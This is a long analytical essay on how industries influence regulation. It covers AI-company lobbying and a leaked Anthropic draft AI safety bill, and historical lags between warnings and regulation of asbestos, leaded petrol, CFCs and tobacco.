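An industry whose preferred candidates lose an election can still influence what the winners do. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008), in *Persistence of Power, Elites and Institutions*, modelled landowners who lose formal power when a country becomes democratic and respond by investing more in lobbying and other informal power. In some versions of the model, the result is a "captured democracy", in which elections continue but the economic institutions chosen favour the old elite. By the same reasoning, an election that goes against AI companies could lead them to spend more on lobbying.

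The experts in Wei and colleagues' study put little weight on campaign money. They mentioned these channels of influence most often:

- setting the agenda, in 15 of the 17 interviews
- advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners with officials, in 13
- influence on academic research, in 10
- control of information, in 9
- the status of executives and technical experts, in 7
- influence on the media, also in 7.

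Donations and gifts came up as an important channel in only four interviews. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, before the AI super PACs existed, so the number might be higher today. None of the interviewees then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. Counting how often experts mention a channel also doesn't measure how well it works.

Companies set the agenda when they persuade officials to see AI as, for instance, a race with China or a choice between safety and innovation. They can also set it by publishing their own safety policies before any law exists. One interviewee thought that announcements such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in effect set the agenda for regulation. SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety frameworks, fits that description. The law may still be a good one, since some voluntary practices may be sensible to make compulsory.

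Expertise gives companies influence because governments have too little of their own. Officials often have to ask a developer how its models work and what went wrong in testing, and the developer can leave out whatever is inconvenient. A former congressional staffer told researchers that companies prefer to argue about technical details, where they have more data than anyone else. Citizens' groups with a legitimate interest in the outcome may then be unable to follow the discussion.

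People also move between government and industry. Wei and colleagues cite a senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, who became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. The experts disagreed about how much this movement matters now, but some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them.

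These channels amount to capture only if the result harms the public. Governments would write worse rules if they never talked to developers. Most of the interviewees did not think the industry had captured American AI policy by early 2024, although many were uneasy about how much influence it had.

### Anthropic's draft bill

The most direct way for an industry to influence a law is to write it. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Because the text leaked, this case is unusually well documented.

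Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine each developer periodically. Developers could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the findings. Evaluators who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) notes that a federal judge, not an agency, would decide whether to halt the model. The bill would also override some state laws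 on disclosure and incident reporting.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic’s draft AI bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from House members Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thinks the draft might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today, and that passing it could prevent stronger rules later. Anthropic replied that the text reflected proposals it had made publicly since June. After the criticism, it said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

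The draft has some merit. It would bind every developer, which no voluntary promise can do, and give outside evaluators a legal role. A high threshold also protects companies from officials who might block a model for political reasons. Companies commonly pay their own evaluators in other fields, including financial auditing, though auditors who depend on their clients for income have sometimes missed serious fraud.

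The word "imminent" is the more serious problem because a law that demands more evidence opens the intervention window later. Even if evaluators concluded that a model could probably help someone build a biological weapon within a year or two, a judge might find that the danger was not imminent. By the time it was imminent, people might already have the model's weights. Preemption would add to the delay by stopping states from requiring some of the reports that could provide the evidence.

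Anthropic may have chosen these terms because they suited its business, because it thought Congress would pass nothing stronger, or because it feared giving a hostile administration the power to block its models. Any of these motives could produce the same draft. Later versions will be better evidence of Anthropic's reasons, particularly if it has to choose between a stricter bill with a good chance of passing and a weaker one it wrote itself.

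## How long societies have taken to act on warnings

Societies have often been slow to act on warnings, and a law that requires proof of imminent danger would make them slower still. The European Environment Agency, the EU's environmental information body, published the best collection of cases, *Late lessons from early warnings*, in 2001 and added a second volume in 2013. It asked specialists to date the early warnings about each hazard, explain how governments used or ignored them, and describe the costs. The first volume has 14 cases, including asbestos, benzene and mad cow disease. The second adds others, such as leaded petrol and the mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

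### Ten hazards from the two volumes

In the table below, the first credible warning is the first report by a competent observer, such as a doctor, inspector or scientist, that linked the hazard to serious harm. The first effective action is the first binding rule that covered the main sources of exposure or pollution in the place named and that officials seriously tried to enforce. Each action is dated by the year the rule was adopted.

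| Hazard and place | First credible warning | First effective action | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos, UK | 1898, factory inspector's report | 1984, licensing and tighter dust limits | 86 |
| Benzene (a solvent), US | 1897, evidence that it poisons bone marrow | 1971, federal workplace limit | 74 |
| Leaded petrol, US | 1925, objections from public health experts | 1973, rules to phase down lead | 48 |
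| PCBs (chemicals used in electrical equipment), US | 1937, tests on animals | 1976, law banning manufacture | 39 |
| Antibiotics to make livestock grow faster, EU | 1969, report of the UK's Swann Committee | 1998, ban on four common drugs | 29 |
| Second-hand tobacco smoke, England | 1981, study of smokers' wives | 2006, smoke-free law | 25 |
| Acid rain, UK | 1968, Swedish research | 1988, European limits on power stations | 20 |
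| DBCP (a pesticide), US | 1961, damage to the testicles of rats | 1977, emergency workplace limit | 16 |
| CFCs (chemicals in sprays and refrigerators), US | 1974, theory of ozone loss | 1978, ban on most aerosol sprays | 4 |
| BSE (mad cow disease), UK | 1986, discovery of the disease | 1988, ban on feeding cattle remains to cattle | 2 |

The lags run from 2 to 86 years, with a median of 27. Some of the dates are debatable. The European Environment Agency's chapter *Twelve late lessons* dates the first skin disease from PCBs to 1899, but commercial production did not begin until 1929, so 1937 seems a fairer start. The CFC lag would be 13 years if it ended with the 1987 treaty that limited CFCs worldwide, and the asbestos lag would be 101 years if it ended with Britain's 1999 ban. None of these changes would alter the median.

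### Asbestos from 1898 to the bans

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists heat. Mining began at Thetford in Canada in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than a hundred products from it, according to Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*. In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger to the health of workers". Under a microscope, the dust particles looked sharp, like broken glass. Other women inspectors made similar observations in 1909 and 1910. No one acted on these observations, although no one had refuted them.

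In 1899 a London doctor, Montague Murray, saw a 33-year-old asbestos worker with lung disease who said he was the only survivor of the ten people in his workroom. Murray told a government inquiry about him in 1906, but added that factories now took considerable trouble to control the dust. The inquiry left asbestos out of its list of causes of industrial disease, and nobody checked what had happened to the other nine workers. By 1918, though, North American insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers.

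In 1930 two British officials, Merewether and Price, published the first health survey of asbestos workers. A quarter of the 363 people they examined had asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, as did 66 per cent of those employed for 20 years or more. The true rates were probably higher, because the survey left out anyone who had already quit through illness. The government responded in 1931 with the world's first asbestos dust regulations. These covered only parts of the manufacturing process and did not cover people who installed or removed asbestos. The authorities brought two prosecutions in 37 years.

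In 1955 the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at a Rochdale asbestos factory had ten times the expected risk of lung cancer. Directors of the company, Turner Brothers, had tried to suppress the finding. In 1960 researchers in South Africa linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. They found earlier exposure in 45 of 47 cases, and some of these patients had played on waste dumps as children. A few months of exposure seemed to be enough to cause the cancer, which took about 40 years to appear.

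Factories gradually reduced their dust, so by the time a study had measured the effect of the old conditions, managers could say that conditions had improved and the danger had passed. Nobody could test that claim for another few decades. Gee and Greenberg call this trap the "latency lacuna". Murray had made much the same claim in 1906. Workers also took comfort from the healthy pensioners at the firm's annual party, because they did not see the colleagues who had died.

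Britain updated its asbestos regulations in 1969 but set a dust limit that took no account of cancer. In 1982 a television documentary followed Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old who had contracted mesothelioma after a few months' work in an asbestos factory. The government responded by tightening the dust limits and, in 1984, licensing asbestos work. France banned asbestos in 1997. Britain and the EU followed in 1998 and 1999, and Canada lost its challenge to the French ban at the World Trade Organization in 2001. A study for Greenpeace estimated that banning asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993 would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims in the Netherlands.

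The United States took longer still. In 1989 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued a rule to phase out most asbestos products. Scientific American's *Asbestos Is Finally Banned in the U.S.* describes how Corrosion Proof Fittings, a company backed by trade associations, defeated the rule in court over the procedure the EPA had followed. The EPA tried again only after Congress restored some of its authority in 2016, and announced a ban in March 2024. The ban covers chrysotile, or white asbestos, the only kind American firms still imported, and gives some chlorine makers years to convert their plants.

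Industry groups challenged this ban in court too. In June 2025 the EPA, by then under the Trump administration, said it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped the plan in July. That left the ban in force and the lawsuit unresolved.

Scientific American counts 126 years from Deane's report to the American asbestos ban in 2024. The figure is a little misleading, because it runs from a British warning to an American rule, and American use of asbestos had fallen greatly long before the ban.

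### How the choice of cases lengthens the lags

The cases in *Late lessons* probably overrepresent slow responses to warnings. The European Environment Agency's *Introduction* (2013) acknowledges that most of them are "false negatives", in which early warnings existed but nobody took preventive action. Suppose a society dealt with 90 out of 100 hazards within five years and took 30 years over the other ten. A book about those ten would report a median lag of 30 years, although the median for all 100 would be under five. However, according to PreventionWeb, five of the stories in the second volume illustrate the benefits of a quick response.

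Warnings also look clearer in hindsight. A historian who knows how many people asbestos killed can search the old reports and find Deane's, but an official in 1898 had that report on four dusty trades among many others and did not know which would matter most. To judge how much attention Deane deserved at the time, a researcher would have to count the similar warnings from the same years that proved unfounded, which can't be done by studying single hazards.

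The selection of cases can also hide delay. The table omits hazards that no government has yet acted on, because they have no end date. Governments took an average of 62 years to respond to the table's four warnings from before 1940, but only 16 years to respond to the six from after 1960. Some of that drop may be progress, but the later warnings have also had less time to go unanswered. For example, a warning from 1969 could not yet have gone 86 years without a response.

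### The count of false alarms

A government that acted on every early warning would sometimes restrict harmless things, and critics of precaution say this happens often. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, written for the second volume. They searched the literature, interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks, and collected 88 cases that somebody had called an overreaction.

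They accepted a case as a regulatory false alarm only if it met two conditions. A regulator had to have acted against the suspected risk, and later evidence had to show with at least "high confidence", meaning a probability of 67 per cent or more, that the risk did not exist. Four cases qualified:

- the US decision in 1976 to vaccinate the whole population against a swine flu epidemic that never came
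- the US decision in 1977 to require labels on saccharin, a sweetener that officials believed could cause cancer
- the reluctance of the US Food and Drug Administration to allow the irradiation of food
- the US decision in 1971 to plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned.

About a third of the 88 cases turned out to be real risks, such as acid rain. In another third, including mobile phones, the evidence was still uncertain. In the rest, regulators had never acted, the critics had looked at only part of the risk, or the remedy threatened to create a new risk.

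Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, welcomed the idea of counting false alarms but objected to an earlier version of the count. Cox argued that its criteria label many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, they treat statistical associations as proven causes and regulators' deliberately cautious assumptions as true values. Even a nonexistent risk could meet these criteria, which might explain why so few false alarms turned up.

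Four out of 88 is also not a false alarm rate, because the 88 are alleged false alarms rather than a sample of precautionary rules, and some of the uncertain cases may yet prove to be false alarms. If only the real risks and the confirmed false alarms count, about one in eight was false (four of 33). The definition also leaves out scares that regulators resisted, such as the one over the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. Some British parents refused the vaccine after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, but health agencies went on recommending it.

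The European Environment Agency's *In conclusion* cites the count as a sign that false alarms are less of a danger than critics sometimes claim. The count supports a narrower conclusion, that people who looked hard for examples of needless regulation found few that are beyond dispute.

### Parson's counter-case

Edward Parson is more hopeful, and argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that rich democracies have managed many technological risks well over the past few decades. He explains the differences between cases by considering knowledge of the risk separately from control, the capacity to act on it. Strength in one can make up for weakness in the other.

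| Type of risk | Example | Record | Knowledge | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New technology, familiar kind of harm | Pollution from a new engine | Good | Strong | Contested, but catches up |
| Complex systems with precaution built in | Civil aviation | Good | Limited | Strong |
| Extreme risks from scientific research | Particle colliders | Good so far | Very weak | Very strong |
| Newly discovered kind of harm | Ozone loss from CFCs | Poor | Weak at first | Weak at first |
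| Harm that depends on how people respond | Smartphones and road safety | Poor | Weak | Weak, because users are so many |
| Loosely defined technologies | Artificial intelligence | Poor | Very weak | Weak, because rules are hard to aim |

Nuclear power is the most surprising of the successes Parson describes, since Collingridge thought it the clearest case of his dilemma. Nobody can reliably calculate the chance of a rare reactor accident. But engineers can add several layers of protection, competent organisations run a small number of plants, and hardly anyone opposes strict safety rules as such. Parson cites a projection of about 4,000 early deaths from cancer after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. By comparison, air pollution from American coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in 2010 alone. Parson adds that a few decades may be too short to judge a risk of rare catastrophes,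 and that nuclear waste and the diversion of material to weapons remain serious problems.

The handling of risks from particle colliders is harder to call a success. A few experts feared that collisions between heavy nuclei might set off a process that would destroy the Earth. Other scientists assessed the risk, and the experiments went ahead without disaster. Parson allows that the safe outcome may have been due to sound judgement or luck.

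He finds that a newly discovered kind of harm predicts difficulty and delay better than a new technology does. Scientists disagree about the mechanism for a while, firms with something to lose join the argument, and the authorities may have no suitable law. The asbestos cancers, PCBs, acid rain and CFCs all fit this description. The *Late lessons* collection draws heavily on such cases, which are among the hardest, and this is another reason not to treat 27 years as typical.

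Parson puts AI among the loosely defined technologies because the name covers many different methods and uses. Treating them as one thing in public debate hides how much they differ in danger. Rules that apply to anything called AI may restrict harmless software and miss harmful systems, and developers can get around a rigid definition, as researchers did when legislators clumsily tried to ban cloning. AI also resembles technologies whose harm depends on how people respond, because a general capability has so many uses.

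Part of what Parson wrote in 2016 is now out of date. California's SB 53 targets large developers of the most powerful models rather than AI in general. Few companies can train such models, so supervising them resembles supervising nuclear plants in that respect. But the politics are quite different, because AI developers and their investors have spent heavily to keep the rules light.

### Delay from ignorance and delay from vested interests

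Each lag between warning and action can be split roughly at the year when a major study or official inquiry made the danger hard to dismiss. The delay before that year came mainly from ignorance, and the delay after it mainly from entrenched interests and official inertia.

| Hazard | When the danger became hard to dismiss | Years before | Years after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1930, Merewether and Price's survey | 32 | 54 |
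| Benzene | 1948, oil industry review calling zero the only absolutely safe level | 51 | 23 |
| Leaded petrol | 1965, study finding unnaturally high lead levels in Americans | 40 | 8 |
| PCBs | 1966, discovery of PCBs in Swedish wildlife | 29 | 10 |
| Antibiotics in livestock | 1969, Swann Committee | 0 | 29 |
| Second-hand smoke | 1986, report of the US Surgeon General | 5 | 20 |
| Acid rain | 1976, results accepted in Norway | 8 | 12 |
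| DBCP | 1977, discovery of infertility in workers | 16 | 0 |
| CFCs | 1976, report of the US National Academy of Sciences | 2 | 2 |
| BSE | 1987, investigation pointing to cattle feed | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 184 | 159 |

Based on these dates, ignorance accounts for about 54 per cent of the delay overall. It accounts for more than half of the delay in four cases, less than half in four and about half in two. These figures only partly support the agency's judgement, in the preface to the 2001 volume, that a lack of political will mattered more than a lack of trusted information.

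But vested interests can cause ignorance. For decades, American knowledge about lead depended heavily on Kehoe, whom the lead industry funded. DBCP's manufacturers had results from rats in 1961, but nobody checked the fertility of the male workers who produced it until 1977. If all the years of doubt about lead and DBCP are attributed to vested interests, the share of the delay due to ignorance falls to 37 per cent.

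Some of the later delay had little to do with money. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* distinguishes opposition by vested interests from the resistance of scientists who want very strong evidence before they accept a cause. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called it "ludicrous" to outlaw asbestos in all circumstances, because asbestos could save more lives than it endangered. Turner Brothers' profits had peaked at almost £9 million two years earlier, and asbestos cartels were working to slow the spread of substitutes. Honest error and commercial interest both favoured delay here, and nobody can say how many of the 54 years each accounts for.

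Some delays did not involve wealthy owners. Norway accepted in 1976 that sulphur emissions were damaging its environment, but Britain did not acknowledge the link until 1985. Britain would have paid for the remedy, and Scandinavia would have received much of the benefit. The four-link argument does not explain this delay, because the state owned most British power stations at the time.

The response to BSE was worse than the dates suggest. According to the European Environment Agency, the ministry in charge answered to the farming industry first and consumers second. In 1988 its expert advisers thought the science might justify banning all cattle brains from human food, but they did not think a ban was politically feasible.

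The amount of proof the law required also affected how long action took. Gee and Stirling, in a later chapter also called *Late lessons from early warnings*, report that a US Supreme Court decision forced regulators to keep gathering more evidence about benzene, which delayed a new workplace standard by ten years. Sweden's 1975 chemicals law required the authorities to act on a "scientific suspicion of risk", and the producer then had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was harmless.

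## How entrenched industries were overcome: leaded petrol, CFCs and tobacco

The makers of leaded petrol, CFCs and cigarettes all spent years disputing the harm their products did. Governments eventually banned leaded petrol and CFCs and restricted cigarettes. Because correction succeeded in all three cases, they can show how a technology is corrected after its industry has become entrenched, but not how often that happens.

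### Leaded petrol stops and returns

In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, a chemist at General Motors (GM), discovered that a little tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Carmakers could then build more powerful engines. According to Kovarik (2005), in *Ethyl-leaded Gasoline*, a penny's worth of lead treated a gallon of petrol, and Midgley calculated that GM could make about $36 million a year from a fifth of the American market. Sales began in February 1923. The next year GM, its part-owner DuPont and Standard Oil of New Jersey joined forces to sell the additive through a new company, the Ethyl Corporation.

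Scientists warned about leaded petrol before it went on sale. In October 1922 the chemist William Mansfield Clark told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked about the danger to the public, GM's Thomas Midgley replied that the companies had thought about it seriously but had no experimental data. GM later paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust fumes. Rosner and Markowitz describe in *A 'Gift of God'?* how the terms of this agreement became stricter until, by August 1924, the bureau needed Ethyl's approval before publishing its papers.

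That October, five of the 49 people who processed tetraethyl lead at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey died within a week, and 35 others suffered tremors, hallucinations or other signs of severe poisoning. Reporters soon learned that workers had also died at a DuPont plant and a GM laboratory. Historians' counts of the deaths at the three sites range from 11 to 19. New York City, Philadelphia and many other cities and states banned leaded petrol.

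The Surgeon General convened a conference in Washington on 20 May 1925. The companies argued that leaded fuel was essential to industrial progress, that the dead workers had been careless and that nobody had shown any danger to the public. Frank Howard of Ethyl called the additive an "apparent gift of God". The Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that poisoning would develop so slowly that leaded petrol would be almost universal before the public or the government noticed. His warning contained most of the dilemma that Collingridge described 55 years later. Henderson had also foreseen the power problem. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* quotes a speech from the month before the conference, in which he asked whether the government would follow scientific experts or let profit override everything else.

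At the end of the conference Ethyl suspended production and sales, and did not resume them for more than nine months. Nobody would have as good a chance to correct the technology for another 45 years. Few motorists depended on leaded petrol, doctors had long known that lead was a cumulative poison, and cities had shown that they could ban the fuel. Henderson wanted the companies to prove the fuel harmless before selling it. Most of the public health officials present thought it unfair to ban a product without proof of harm, and the Surgeon General appointed a committee of scientists to look for evidence of harm.

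The committee had seven months, in which it examined 252 men, mostly drivers and garage workers, and found no good grounds for a ban on leaded petrol. It also warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. One member estimated the public's exposure from a laboratory result that Ethyl supplied, but independent measurements in the 1960s were far higher than that estimate. The Public Health Service never did the further research. Ethyl and GM funded the studies of the next 40 years, and the committee's provisional finding was treated as final because nobody outside the industry had the job of revisiting it.

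Howard and Midgley had also told the public that lead had no substitute, but Kovarik shows that they knew otherwise. Midgley had driven to an engineers' meeting in 1921 on a blend containing 30 per cent alcohol, and about two dozen countries used such blends. It is harder to say whether alcohol would have cost motorists much more, since contemporary estimates ran from 10 cents to two dollars a gallon.

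### Kehoe's science and Patterson's challenge

By the mid-1930s at least 70 per cent of American petrol contained lead. In 1936 the Federal Trade Commission ordered competitors to stop criticising leaded petrol. Most of what anyone knew about its effects came from Robert Kehoe, who was Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that Ethyl, GM and DuPont had founded with a gift of $130,000. Collingridge called this kind of dependence on one or two authorities the Kehoe problem.

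Kehoe taught that lead occurs naturally in the body, that the body can cope with it, that it does no harm below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below it. His evidence had a flaw that critics had pointed out in 1925. He compared workers who handled tetraethyl lead with others in the same factory, found lead in both groups and concluded that it was normal. He later found lead in farmers outside Mexico City and drew the same conclusion.

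Suppose, using invented numbers, that a human body naturally contains 1 unit of lead, but in a polluted world farmers carry 100 and factory workers carry 150. If researchers mistakenly treat the farmers as unexposed, the workers seem to have only 50% more lead than normal, when they have 150 times the natural level and the farmers have 100 times. When a pollutant has reached everybody, researchers can't find an unexposed group for comparison, and the harm looks normal.

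The geochemist Clair Patterson found the natural level of lead by accident while measuring lead in rocks to date the Earth. He had to remove so much contamination from his laboratory that he began to ask where it came from. He studied old ice, ocean fish and ancient remains, and concluded that modern people carried hundreds of times as much lead as their preindustrial ancestors. In 1965 a journal asked Kehoe to review Patterson's article. Kehoe called its reasoning "remarkably naïve" but recommended publication so that others could demolish it. That suggests he believed his own theory, since he would have had good reason to block the article if he had known the theory was false.

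The industry responded less openly to Patterson. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that visitors from Ethyl offered him research money for favourable results. After he refused, he lost contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute, and trustees of his university asked his department to dismiss him. Needleman himself later faced similar attacks over his studies of lead and children's intelligence.

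Interested parties had also influenced medical journals. In 1925 the *American Journal of Public Health* ran an unsigned editorial supporting the "complete safety" of leaded petrol for the public. Its author, Emery Hayhurst, sat on the journal's editorial committee, and readers did not know he was a paid consultant to Ethyl. The journal in effect apologised 60 years later, according to Rosner (2026), who testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead.

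Patterson and Kehoe both testified in 1966 before Senator Edmund Muskie, whose hearings established that lead might harm people who had no obvious symptoms. But when officials later wrote rules on leaded petrol, they avoided relying on Patterson's work, mainly because they could not easily relate his findings to specific amounts of lead in petrol. They also feared that the industry, which had worked hard to dispute his studies, might discredit the studies in court and get the rules overturned. His main contribution was to end the period in which only the industry's scientists spoke on the subject.

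### Carmakers turn against lead

When GM sold its share of Ethyl in 1962, it had been working on catalytic converters for at least four years. These devices clean exhaust gases by passing them over metals such as platinum, but lead ruins the converters. The sale meant that a company that had created the market for lead no longer had money in it, though Kovarik's dates don't prove that GM foresaw the conflict.

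The conflict became public in early 1970, when California was about to impose strict limits on smog. A *Business Week* article from that February, *Who foots the tab for lead-free gas?*, describes carmakers and oil companies arguing over who should pay to remove lead from petrol. Henry Ford II wrote to the heads of 19 oil companies asking how soon they could remove it. The American Petroleum Institute estimated that converting refineries would cost $4.2 billion. Universal Oil Products, which hoped to sell both the refining equipment and catalytic converters, called such figures "self serving". Ethyl, which earned about 40 per cent of its $509 million in annual sales from lead additives, built a test car to prove that engines could meet the standards using leaded petrol.

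The Clean Air Act of December 1970 strengthened the carmakers' position by requiring cuts of 90 per cent in three pollutants other than lead. Even before it passed, GM had announced that all its 1971 models would run on unleaded petrol, as *CLEANER AIR Unleaded petrol in America* reported that October. Public pressure for clean air turned one powerful industry against another, because a law against smog had made lead a threat to the carmakers' next product.

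### The lead rules and the Ethyl decision

The EPA, founded in 1970, issued two rules in 1973. The first, in January, required larger filling stations to sell unleaded petrol for cars with catalytic converters. The second, issued at the end of the year to protect health, required refiners to cut the average lead content of all petrol in steps, from 2.2 grams per gallon to 0.5 grams by 1979.

Two newly hired officials, both in their first jobs, wrote much of the health rule on leaded petrol. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation*, recall that colleagues left them alone because few expected them to succeed. The federal departments of health, transportation and commerce opposed the rule. A lobbyist for a lead company offered Hanson a job at a much higher salary. Industry witnesses predicted that up to 50 refineries might close,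 but only one small, old refinery closed and blamed the rules. During the oil shortage of 1973, a newspaper advertisement claimed that removing lead would waste a million barrels of oil a day, while the EPA estimated 30,000. The agency finally decided only because the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, obtained a court order giving it 30 days to do so.

Ethyl, DuPont and others then sued. The Clean Air Act let the EPA act against fuel additives that "will endanger" public health, and the companies argued that this required proof of actual harm from petrol alone. Two of three judges agreed in December 1974. The full D.C. Circuit reversed that decision in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), holding that the agency could act on a significant risk before anyone had proved the harm, and could count lead from petrol together with lead from food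 and paint. The vote was five to four, as Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) notes. The dissenting judges thought that only past harm could convincingly prove future harm.

If the decision had adopted the companies' reading of the law, which required proof of harm, the cuts would have started several years later. Both sides accepted that the studies of airborne lead were inconclusive, and Needleman did not publish his best-known study, which linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence scores, until 1979.

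How much credit the carmakers deserve is debatable. Converters alone would have eventually removed most lead, but slowly, because drivers keep old cars for years. In 1985, a decade after converters became common, 40 per cent of petrol sold was still leaded. The health rule also cut lead in fuel for older cars, and it would have limited lead even if someone had invented a converter that tolerated it. But the rule survived by one vote, and it might well have failed if carmakers had joined the oil and lead companies in opposing it. The EPA reduced the limit to 0.1 grams in 1986, and the law banned leaded petrol for road vehicles from January 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

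### CFCs and the Montreal Protocol

Midgley also helped to invent chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, in 1928. They replaced refrigerants that could poison people or catch fire, and manufacturers later used them in aerosol sprays, foams and solvents. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland explained in *Nature* why such stable chemicals might be dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom then destroys ozone in two steps:

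Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The reaction does not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer blocks much of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

DuPont made about half of America's CFCs. In newspaper advertisements in 1975, it called the theory that CFCs damage the ozone layer unproven, but promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Aerosol sprays were the easiest use to give up, because manufacturers could switch to cheaper propellants or hand pumps. The household products company S. C. Johnson dropped CFCs from its sprays that year, and many consumers stopped buying aerosols. Much of the market for CFC sprays had already disappeared by the time the United States banned most of them in 1978. Canada, Sweden and Norway also restricted them.

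CFCs were harder to phase out in refrigerators, foams and solvents. In the late 1970s DuPont found replacements that worked but would cost several times as much. When the EPA suggested limits on all CFC production in 1980, manufacturers and users formed an alliance to oppose them. The Reagan administration let the proposal drop, and DuPont wound down its search for replacements. World production, which had fallen after 1974, began to rise again. The window for restricting the remaining uses had closed, although the evidence against CFCs still stood.

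Three things reopened the debate over regulating CFCs. In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling by more than a third each spring, a loss that no model had predicted. The Natural Resources Defense Council had sued the EPA for failing to regulate, and won a timetable for a decision. And American producers began to fear that the US would restrict them while their European competitors remained unrestricted, which made a treaty more attractive to them than a national law. In September 1986 DuPont said that it would support worldwide limits, and that substitutes could be ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

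Some historians treat DuPont's change as a business strategy. In their view, customers would not buy a more expensive refrigerant while CFCs were legal, so a ban would make the new refrigerant profitable. Edward Parson's *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) gives more weight to the treaty, because many firms discovered workable alternatives only after it obliged them to look. In both accounts, substitutes became feasible partly because firms expected a rule, so a government that waits for a finished substitute before acting may prevent one from being developed.

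The Montreal Protocol, which 24 countries and the European Community signed in September 1987, required rich countries to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s and gave poorer countries ten more years. Members agreed to restrict trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, which made staying out expensive. The treaty was a precaution, because scientists had not yet settled what caused the ozone loss over Antarctica.

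DuPont still resisted a complete ban. In early March 1988 its chief executive told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Later that month a NASA panel reported that ozone was also thinning over the northern hemisphere, and within days DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs, keeping the promise it had made in 1975. Members of the treaty agreed in 1990 to end production by 2000, and in 1992 brought the date for rich countries forward to 1996. They also set up a fund to cover poorer countries' conversion costs. Every member of the United Nations has since joined the treaty.

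### Why CFCs were easier than lead

The two industries had a good deal in common, including DuPont. The table sets out what differed.

| | Leaded petrol | CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Ethyl and DuPont supplied about 80% of the US additive market in 1970 | DuPont made about half of US output and a quarter of the world's |
| Importance to the main producer | About 40% of Ethyl's sales | About 2% of DuPont's sales |
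| Who could sell the substitute | Mainly oil refiners and equipment makers | Largely the same chemical companies |
| Visibility of the harm | Low, since most affected children looked well | High after 1985, when satellite images showed the ozone hole |
| From first warning to first national rule | About 50 years | 4 years for sprays |

Concentration does not explain the difference, because a few firms dominated both markets. Having few producers makes resistance easier to organise, as Olson's theory predicts, but it also means governments have fewer parties to persuade and inspect.

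Who would profit from the replacement mattered more. Lead makers lost their market to refiners, whereas DuPont could replace cheap CFCs with a more expensive substitute and keep its customers. Needleman recalls asking a DuPont employee why the company, which also made lead additives, had not developed a safer one. The man replied that its economists expected petrol sales to level off, so spending $100 million on research would not pay. One conversation over dinner is thin evidence, but it fits this explanation, since DuPont made the same kind of calculation for both products and reached opposite results.

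Visible damage also helped efforts to restrict CFCs, though mostly in the later stages, since the ban on CFC sprays came seven years before anyone had seen the ozone hole. The harm from leaded petrol was harder to show because a child's loss of a few points of intelligence could not be photographed.

### Tobacco and the manufacture of doubt

Cigarette makers had no safe substitute to sell, and no other large industry needed cigarettes to disappear. But they faced strong independent evidence from the start. In 1950 the epidemiologists Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill reported that of 649 men with lung cancer in London hospitals, only 2 were non-smokers, compared with 27 of 649 men with other illnesses. The odds of lung cancer were about 14 times as high among smokers. American researchers published similar findings that year, and in 1953 others produced tumours in mice by painting tobacco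 tar on their skin.

The heads of the main American tobacco companies met in New York that December and hired a public relations firm. In January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in more than 400 newspapers. They said that the experiments were not conclusive and promised to fund a research committee. Much of the research that followed was respectable science on other possible causes of cancer, and it helped the companies because a spokesman could always say that scientists were still looking. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson summarized the method as "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 memo.

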